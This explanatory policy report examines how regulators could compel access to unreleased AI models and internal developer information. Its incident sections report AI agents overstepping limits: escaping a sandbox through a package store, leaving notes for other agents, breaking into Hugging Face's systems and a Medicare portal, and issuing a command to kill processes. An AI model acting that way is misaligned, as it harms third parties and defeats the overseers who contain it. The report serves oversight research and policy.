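# Compulsory Regulator Access to Unreleased AI Models and Internal Developer Information

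## What a regulator cannot see from outside an AI company

Compulsory regulator access is the legal power of a public body to learn that an AI system exists inside a company, question the people who built it, and test it, while keeping the company's secrets safe. This power is needed when a law applies special duties or prohibitions once a system reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to automate AI research or to outperform people at nearly every task ("superintelligence"). The agency, panel or official that must establish whether a particular system has reached the threshold is the determining body.

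The AI systems that matter most to a regulator are the hardest for it to examine. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, have their strongest models for weeks or months before the public can use them, and some models are never released. Some developers give government testers access by voluntary agreement. Beyond that, a government largely depends on what the company chooses to tell it about an unreleased model.

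In an invented case, Company A owns 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and takes in $50 billion a year. It has trained Model X, which its staff will use for four months before the planned launch. During those months, nobody outside the company can send the model a prompt.

### From pretraining to release

Developing a model starts with pretraining. The developer runs a very large amount of text, code and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The developer knows which data it used, how many chips ran for how long, and how the checkpoints (copies saved along the way) scored on tests. Outsiders can see buildings, chip orders and electricity demand.

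Those outside signs are of some use. Suppose each of Company A's accelerators sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in training, a modest figure for recent chips. The whole fleet then performs 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale at which US frontier-AI statutes begin to apply, in about 23 days. It could do so five times in four months. A regulator that knows only the chip count can therefore conclude that Company A is able to train a model of that size. It cannot conclude that Company A has done so, because a company with $50 billion in revenue is presumably using many of those chips to serve customers. It also cannot tell from the chip count what the resulting model can do.

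In post-training, the developer trains the network further on examples, ratings of its answers and practice tasks, many of which now involve writing code and operating a computer. This stage produces most of the behaviour users would recognise, including the refusal of dangerous requests. Company A now has test results with the safeguards on and off, and logs of what the model did in its practice environments. Outsiders see none of this unless the model's actions reach somebody else's computers, which happened twice in the summer of 2026.

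*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organization that developed it, and describes how much this use can differ from what customers get. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which the developer has trained to comply with any request. The system may read proprietary code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Company A knows who uses Model X, with which permissions, how much of the engineering it does and what has gone wrong, while the public has only the company's own statements and whatever employees choose to disclose.

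Users, researchers, journalists and competitors start producing evidence outside the company's control only when a model is released. The version they examine has refusal training and content filters. Company A's staff spent four months with a less restricted version that no customer will ever see.

### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists call this information asymmetry, in which one side knows facts that the other side needs but cannot observe. It includes hidden information about the thing itself, in this case how capable Model X is, and hidden action, in this case what Company A does with Model X and how it guards it. A health insurer faces both, since it cannot see how ill an applicant is today or how the applicant will live once insured.

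In practice, a finding about capability needs more than the hidden information.

What a model can do depends on how it is deployed. Model X running as several thousand copies, with write access to Company A's code and permission to start experiments, can do much more than Model X in a chat window, even though the weights are the same. Kwon and Casper also point out that a company can change an internal system after assessing it, for instance by training it on the company's own codebase, so that it handles the internal environment much better than the tested version. The determining body would have to know about those choices to know what it was judging.

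Test scores also depend on how the company runs the tests. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. A low score after a month of serious elicitation is stronger evidence that the model lacks a capability than a low score after a careless afternoon, and only Company A knows how much effort went into the score it reports.

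Internal use of a model also produces evidence that a regulator cannot see from outside. If the legal question is whether Model X can automate AI research, four months of records showing which experiments it designed and how often a person had to step in may be better evidence than any benchmark. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has said that deployment reveals safety-relevant behaviours that pre-deployment evaluations miss. In its example, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, a model in internal use found many stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI had paused internal access to the model and then restored it in limited form several weeks before the public read about the incident.

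### The idea of "visibility", and what the laws made of it

Proposals to let regulators see into this process predate the laws that now attempt it. In the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called for processes to set safety standards, mechanisms to ensure compliance, and registration and reporting requirements that would give regulators "visibility" into frontier development. They proposed to provide that visibility through disclosure regimes, monitoring and whistleblower protection. One reason was that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection, so they wanted the rules to cover models that *could* have such capabilities, without waiting for proof. They acknowledged that their definition of these models was not yet precise enough for a statute.

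Kwon and Casper, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how four adopted or proposed frameworks treat internal deployment. These were the EU's AI Act together with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models; California's SB 53, signed in September 2025; New York's RAISE Act, signed that December; and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. They found some form of three gaps in every framework, though they did not score them. The first is scope ambiguity, where the text leaves it unclear whether internal use triggers any duty. The second is static compliance, where the law assesses a system at fixed points although the system keeps changing. The third is information asymmetry, where regulators cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist, how capable they are or how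 the company uses them.

| Framework | Scope ambiguity | Static compliance | Information asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Seems to cover systems a company puts into service for its own use; exempts those built solely for scientific research | Requires reassessment after a material change, but the provider judges what is material | Ties detailed model reports to market release; for internal systems regulators get mainly a high-level description of processes, plus reports of serious incidents |
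| California SB 53 | Covers internal use but does not define "extensively" | Quarterly summaries and a yearly review; the company sets the criteria for disclosing changes | Summaries without the underlying data; 15 days to report incidents; no register of developers and no independent verification |
| New York RAISE Act | Same undefined term; reaches only models with a link to New York | Same as California | Summaries without the underlying data; 72 hours to report incidents; the register lists developers but not their internal systems |
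| AIREA (federal bill) | No enforcement against a system that stays inside the company | Yearly updates to Congress; treats deployment as a single event | The Department of Energy could demand code, data and model weights, but must already know whom to ask |

The last cell of the table holds the paper's most important argument. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, then checks compliance. For a model kept inside the company, the regulator cannot demand the facts that would establish jurisdiction (how much computation went into the model, what it can do, whether staff rely on it) until it has jurisdiction. Even a very strong power to demand documents can therefore go unused for years because the regulator does not know there is anything to demand. Kwon and Casper credit New York's register with solving part of this problem,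 since the state will at least know which companies to watch.

Model X illustrates their point about static compliance. If the California rules applied to Company A, it would submit one quarterly summary, or at most two, during four months of internal use. Between summaries, its engineers could retrain the model on company data every day and connect it to new tools. Company A would not have to disclose these changes as long as each one, taken alone, fell below the threshold it had set for itself.

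Kwon and Casper analyze legal texts rather than enforcement, and they say that key boundaries in the EU rules remain untested. Their claim that internal deployment generates no external signals now looks slightly too strong. In July 2026 an unreleased model generated a very conspicuous one, though for five days the public could not tell where it came from.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, with some safeguards disabled. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out through Artifactory, a store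 of software packages that OpenAI hosted for them. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training runs probe Artifactory, leave notes there for other agents and finally reach the internet through it | Around 26 May an OpenAI team observes the notes and the forbidden internet access |
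| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning activity inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agent traffic knocks Artifactory offline; OpenAI finds an administrator-level compromise and rebuilds the system | Responders know of the break-in; the leaders in charge of incident response do not see the significance of the notes |
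| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests; the next day agents are on the internet again | OpenAI does not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI does not detect it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent | The public knows of the attack; Hugging Face does not know whose agent it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI does not know that it is asking about its own agents |
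| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Both companies realise that they are investigating one incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted the exchange that led to the realisation. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

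Fifty-five days passed between the first sighting of forbidden internet access and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders have little besides OpenAI's account of those weeks. Hugging Face's investigation found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which corroborates the link between the two companies. OpenAI brought in two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alerts of May and June, which bear most directly on what the company knew.

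By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run them. On 29 July, it found one more checkpoint from the family still running with a little traffic. If a regulator had asked on 23 July for a list of active models from that family, OpenAI's honest answer would have omitted that checkpoint.

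Ten members of the US House, from both parties, cited the episode in a letter that September. According to ExecutiveGov, they noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the compromise for a week, and they called voluntary self-reporting insufficient.

### The Medicare portal

The other case took much longer to surface. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent, again without the usual safeguards, was researching spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what it did, based on documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program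 files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI discovered its agent's access to a Medicare portal only because it reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident, according to the company's own statement, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The review covered billions of runs, and the security team had written up the Medicare access by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public.

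The government was slow as well. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September. That afternoon, someone from the responsible minister's office texted to ask whether the agency had involved the Australian AI Safety Institute, the government's specialists on such systems, and was told it had not.

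On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that the Medicare case did not appear to be among them, possibly because incidents that affect a third party go on a slower track.

Of the 84 days between the access and the email, about 55 passed before OpenAI had written up the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the later period, because during the first 55 days nobody at the company had anything to report. If a rule like New York's 72-hour deadline had applied from 12 August, Australia would have been told by 15 August, 26 days sooner. California's 15-day deadline would have saved two weeks. Whether such a limited intrusion would be reportable under either statute is a separate question.

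The law could require developers to look for problems, and start the reporting deadline when a competent company would have noticed one. That would probably help, and Kwon and Casper list continuous logging among the options. But the Hugging Face timeline shows that OpenAI's tools did raise the alarm, and that its responders traced the activity to the right test but misjudged what it meant. A developer that misunderstands its own model will repeat its mistakes in its reports. To check those reports, a regulator needs the logs, the model, and people who can interpret them. Interpreting them is difficult, since OpenAI's own on-call specialists had the evidence on 27 June and let the run continue.

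On 10 November, the Australian government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review and accepted them all, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that disclosure remains at the companies' discretion until legislation passes, and describes plans for a regulator that would evaluate models itself. Such an evaluation could show what an agent like this one can do, but it would not have revealed what the agent did on 18 June, which was in OpenAI's own records for eight weeks before anyone at the company read them.

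## Access that developers grant by agreement

Some governments test frontier models before public release with the developers' consent. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this work. In Britain, the AI Security Institute does. Neither body is a regulator or can order a company to hand over a model, so both rely on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. The Trump administration has since announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let US officials evaluate advanced models before release, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*.

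Both institutes have moved from "safety" towards national security, as the British defence think tank RUSI observes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In late September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by October the American institute, CAISI, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports.

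### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 40 partner organizations access so that they could fix flaws before criminals found them. The announcement led to an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. A briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that he had refused to sign on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Pompilio notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

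Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model", but depends on developers to come forward.

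A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides choose those partners together. The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The section states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

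Suppose Company A takes part in good faith. It plans to launch Model X around day 120, after four months of internal use, and to give trusted partners access two weeks earlier, on day 106. The government's 30 days then begin on day 76 at the earliest, so Company A's staff use Model X for almost eleven weeks while the government has no access under this provision. Company A could approach the NSA sooner, but the order does not require it to. If Company A decided never to share Model X with anyone outside, the 30 days would never begin. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so this provision would not have given the government access to it.

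The classified tests also measure only hacking ability. Hacking and AI research both involve a lot of programming, so the results would be relevant to a body that needed to know whether Model X could automate AI research, but the body would need other tests to reach a finding.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the government did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified. On 4 August, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

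The public knows about the contents from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reported that the government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. It was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

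Industry had marked up an earlier draft, but even the participants have no copy of the final version. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies rely largely on memory. The final version had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. Officials presented it two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

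Companies that were not invited had to decide whether to join without knowing the terms, a problem Semafor raised before the meeting in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left out developers of open-source models and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

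Secrecy of this kind weakens the agreements, because outsiders who don't know what a company promised can't notice when it falls short. Those outsiders include reporters and rival companies, who would normally put some pressure on a company to keep a voluntary commitment.

### The export-control directive against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export-control law rather than the voluntary process to restrict access to two Anthropic models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class technology for general use, on 9 June. RUSI reports that Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to avoid breaching the directive.

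The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that another private organization had raised and that adversaries might have exploited. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government justified the directive with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. After the G7 summit in mid-June, the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which suggests that they had no agreed scale when the directive went out. The government lifted the restriction on Fable after weeks of private talks, and the model returned with tighter safeguards.

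OpenAI launched next. On 26 June, it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* centres on these events and argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic.

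That seems likely, though OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate. RUSI notes that early-access arrangements can help a company win government contracts, and that a company in a dispute with the government has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access.

The directive also shows that the government can control a model without learning about it. Lutnick's letter determined who could use Anthropic's models, even inside the company, which the June order does not attempt. But the letter alone gave officials no test results, documents or better understanding of the jailbreak. If the government sent Company A the same letter, it could lock the foreign engineers out of Model X on the first day and still not know whether Model X can automate AI research. The episode might even make access harder to get, because a company that had to withdraw its model after showing it to officials has some reason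 to show them less next time.

### Europe's request for Mythos

The European Commission had wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model since the spring. Britain's AI Security Institute already had access, the only body outside the United States that Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* names as having it. Commission officials met Anthropic's leaders in San Francisco in late May, and Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 1 June, the Commission spoke only of "productive meetings" and possible future access, according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic*.

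One difficulty with the terms was the open question of how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. A tester that uses a model on the developer's servers may reveal its own code and interests to the developer, which a cybersecurity agency has good reason to care about. StartupCafe, citing CNBC, reported that European access also needed American approval, and that the US government had at first opposed giving Mythos to foreign governments. Lutnick's directive then cut off access for foreigners altogether.

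OpenAI was more accommodating, though accounts differ on when the EU got access. StartupCafe reports that the EU got access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, in May. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the EU got access to OpenAI's tool in July, after months of requests. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used an OpenAI model to check an EU project's code and found four flaws, one of them serious.

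The dispute over Mythos ended on 10 September, when the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which was already out by then. Britain's institute, which had been among the first to test the original, did not get 5.1 either, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA waited only about a week after launch for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*.

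The Commission's account suggests that ENISA's access was negotiated, since its spokesman said it followed "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. TecnoAndroid instead presents the Mythos test as an early use of the powers that the Commission gained under the AI Act in August. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission did demand information from both companies in October about their agents' intrusions, after finding their voluntary disclosures inadequate.

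ENISA first tested Mythos five months after the model was announced, partly because Anthropic needed the US government's consent even if it was willing to grant access. A European power to compel access would not have removed that requirement, and while the American restrictions lasted, it could have left Anthropic facing contradictory orders.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised something similar. These evaluators could follow a model through training, talk to staff and investigate incidents, whereas outside testers usually get a nearly finished model for a short time.

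OpenAI had already run a pilot with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. It began on 21 July, the day the company took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic announced a larger arrangement with METR on 15 October. The terms in the table come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

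| | OpenAI pilot | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two researchers, for three weeks | Six METR employees |
| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff; OpenAI escorted the researchers, whose devices never left the premises | Company laptops, office space and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Publication | A broad summary of a 61-page report | METR's own assessments, without prior approval |
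| Redactions | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions themselves | Limited to categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture; METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified |

The public summary of OpenAI's pilot appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI said that by then it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

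Anthropic has sorted its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organization SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish freely. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in mid-October, although Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this relationship alongside an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

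On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made a broader promise by signing a two-page accord at the White House, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarizes. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

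None of these arrangements gives information directly to a determining body. The accord's auditors report to company boards, and METR reports to the public. If METR's six people concluded that one of Anthropic's internal models could automate AI research, the government would most likely learn of it from METR's report, and METR would have no legal duty to answer the government's questions.

### The dispute over voluntary access

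Defenders of voluntary access can point to its speed. The METR team had desks at Anthropic about a month after Amodei's proposal, whereas Congress has not yet passed a law on pre-release testing. Defenders can also argue that developers trust voluntary partners more. RUSI observes that developers are wary of granting access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, and a legal demand seems unlikely to produce the same candour. Cooperation also builds expertise. CAISI and two other agencies drew on what CAISI had learned from testing frontier models when they published ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents in October. BGR considers a voluntary framework "a workable starting point", though it allows that some may disagree with the 30-day window.

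The trust argument was stronger before June. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. But it objects that the president now decides which standards models must meet, who sees them early and when companies can release them, without authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. It gives a hypothetical example in which the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee.

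The Cato Institute opposes licensing but reaches a similar conclusion. It considers pre-approval like the Food and Drug Administration's deeply flawed but better than the present arrangement, because a formal process at least has technical criteria, published reasons and a route of appeal. Without them, the government can use any available legal tool against a company it dislikes. The worry has some basis, since Anthropic had been fighting the Department of Defense since February over an attempt to designate it a "supply chain risk".

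Both organizations want Congress to legislate, but their arguments mainly concern the power to stop a release, which a law on access need not include. Congress could give an agency the right to examine Model X and leave Company A free to launch it. The fear of retaliation would remain, because an agency could still single out a disfavoured company for intrusive demands. Published criteria and judicial review would limit that risk, but the unpublished framework offers the public neither.

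Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace government review, and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances for it. He and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its initial release or after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

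### What a legal duty would change

Secrecy is one weakness of the present arrangements that would survive a change to compulsory access. METR can publish more about Anthropic than the US government has published about its own framework, and a compulsory test by the NSA might well stay classified. Voluntary access explains why terms differ so much between companies, since each negotiates its own, but it does not explain the secrecy.

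Timing raises a similar problem. The blind period of almost eleven weeks in the Model X case arises because access is timed by counting back from release, and the American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, also appears to count from release. In that case, Company A would have to hand over Model X, but it could first use the model internally for most of the four months. To close that gap, a law would have to start the duty when internal use begins or when training ends.

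Developers can refuse access only when it is voluntary. The companies at the August meeting all agreed to take part, so outright refusal has so far been a smaller problem than delay. But an agreement binds only those who sign it, and a developer that expected an unwelcome finding would have the strongest reason not to sign.

The most serious gap is that the developer chooses which model to share, and testers may not know that another version exists. Company A could give the government the launch version of Model X, with its refusal training and filters, while its own staff used a helpful-only version, and it could do so without saying anything false about the test. ENISA and Britain's institute knew that Mythos 5.1 existed when they did not get it, but testers cannot ask for an internal version they have never heard of. METR's team at Anthropic is probably in the best position to notice one,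 since it has tools like those of the company's own risk teams and should be able to see which models staff are using. However, it works at only one company and has no duty to tell a government what it finds.

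## Notifying the regulator that an unreleased model exists

A regulator cannot demand documents about a model it doesn't know exists, so the strong document powers in a bill like AIREA could go unused. Lawmakers can prevent this by requiring developers to tell the regulator about unreleased models before it asks.

A duty to notify the regulator of an unreleased model has a trigger, a deadline, required contents and a rule on updates. The trigger is an event such as the start of a large training run, and the deadline is how long the developer then has to give notice. The notice can be brief, listing the model's name, the computation it took or will take, the main dates, the company's plans for it and a contact person. A first notice does not have to establish what the model can do, since its purpose is to let the regulator start asking questions.

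Updates matter because models keep changing. If Company A filed a notice when it started training Model X and never updated it, the regulator's file would still describe an untested network months later, when the model might be running Company A's experiments.

### Which event should start the clock

Suppose Company A trains Model X on its whole fleet of 100,000 accelerators. Each accelerator can perform at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but achieves 35% of that in training, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The fleet then performs 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

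- It passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, after about 286,000 seconds, or 3.3 days.
- It passes 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, after about 33 days.

At a sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, the rate in the earlier estimate, the larger run would take 23 days. Nobody outside Company A could tell which figure is right, which is a good reason to make the company report its count.

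Suppose training lasts 40 days and uses about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Staff begin using the model on day 0, and it launches on day 120.

| Trigger | When Model X sets it off | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to train above 10²⁶ FLOP | Before day −40 | Plans change, and a company can plan a run that stops just short |
| Training passes 10²⁶ FLOP | Day −7 | Some very capable models need less computation |
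| Tests show a dangerous capability | Whenever Company A runs good enough tests | The developer chooses the date and the effort |
| Staff begin to use the model | Day 0 | The law must separate "use" from testing |
| Release | Day 120 | Some models never reach it |

Capability is what the determining body has to judge, but a duty to notify that begins with an alarming test result gives developers a reason to test late or lightly. A trigger based on training computation avoids this problem because developers must budget for computation long before training begins and have no reason to put off counting it. However, computation is a weak indicator of what a model can do.

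Internal deployment is the notification trigger closest to the risk, but it is the hardest to define because people who test a model are also using it. SB 53 uses the word "extensively" without defining it. A clearer trigger might be the first time anyone outside the training and testing teams uses the model for real work, or the first time the model gets permission to change the company's code. Company A's access logs would record both events.

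The usefulness of the deadline also depends on the trigger. If Company A had two weeks to notify after Model X passed 10²⁶ FLOP, its notice would be due on day 7, a week after staff began working with the model. If the two weeks ran from the decision to train, the notice would be due around the start of training.

A law can use more than one trigger. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert study that preceded SB 53, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) judged computation the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost but thought it worked best in combination with other measures. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in an outline of possible legislation, proposing mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers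 Warn*. A regulator that received those assessments would learn of Model X at both points. The best available way to find unreleased models seems to be a computation threshold combined with a second notice at first internal use. The regulator could use the threshold to identify which models to examine and the second notice to judge when a review is urgent.

### How the compute count goes wrong

Counting FLOP is easy when a developer trains one network in one run and then stops, but few developers now work that way.

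Post-training complicates the count because it can continue for as long as the model is in use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. If Company A stopped pretraining at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after 26 days, and let staff use the result while a tenth of the fleet carried on with reinforcement learning, the model would cross California's threshold only after staff had used it for 66 days. Some of the most important improvements, such as better tools, longer working sessions and a few thousand extra copies, add nothing to the count because they require no training.

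Distillation is a larger gap. The developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers produced by a big "teacher" model, and the student can come close to the teacher on many tasks with a fraction of the computation. If Company A distilled Model X into a student using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the student would be over the European threshold but at a fifth of the Californian one. SB 53 adds up the computation a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", but a student is usually a new network with its own training run, and the statute does not mention distillation.

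This may not matter much for Company A, since the teacher is above the threshold and the company already has duties. The problem is a rival that trains a student model on answers it bought or scraped from Model X, because that rival has no large teacher in-house and might never cross any threshold.

Lawmakers have tried to deal with this. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which should include a teacher model's answers but not the teacher's own training. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. That was before the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

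Splitting a training run between several data centres makes it harder to detect from outside but does not change its total compute. The count changes if the developer trains separate networks and joins them afterwards. For example, a developer could train three networks with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and add a program that sends every question to the most suitable one. Training all three would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and users might not notice any difference from a single large model, but SB 53 has no rule for adding the three together.

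The count can also come out too high. SB 53 counts all "integer or floating-point operations" equally, whatever their precision. Many chips do roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If Company A's chips did, the company could cross 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days by using 8-bit numbers, with a model no better than the slower run would have produced.

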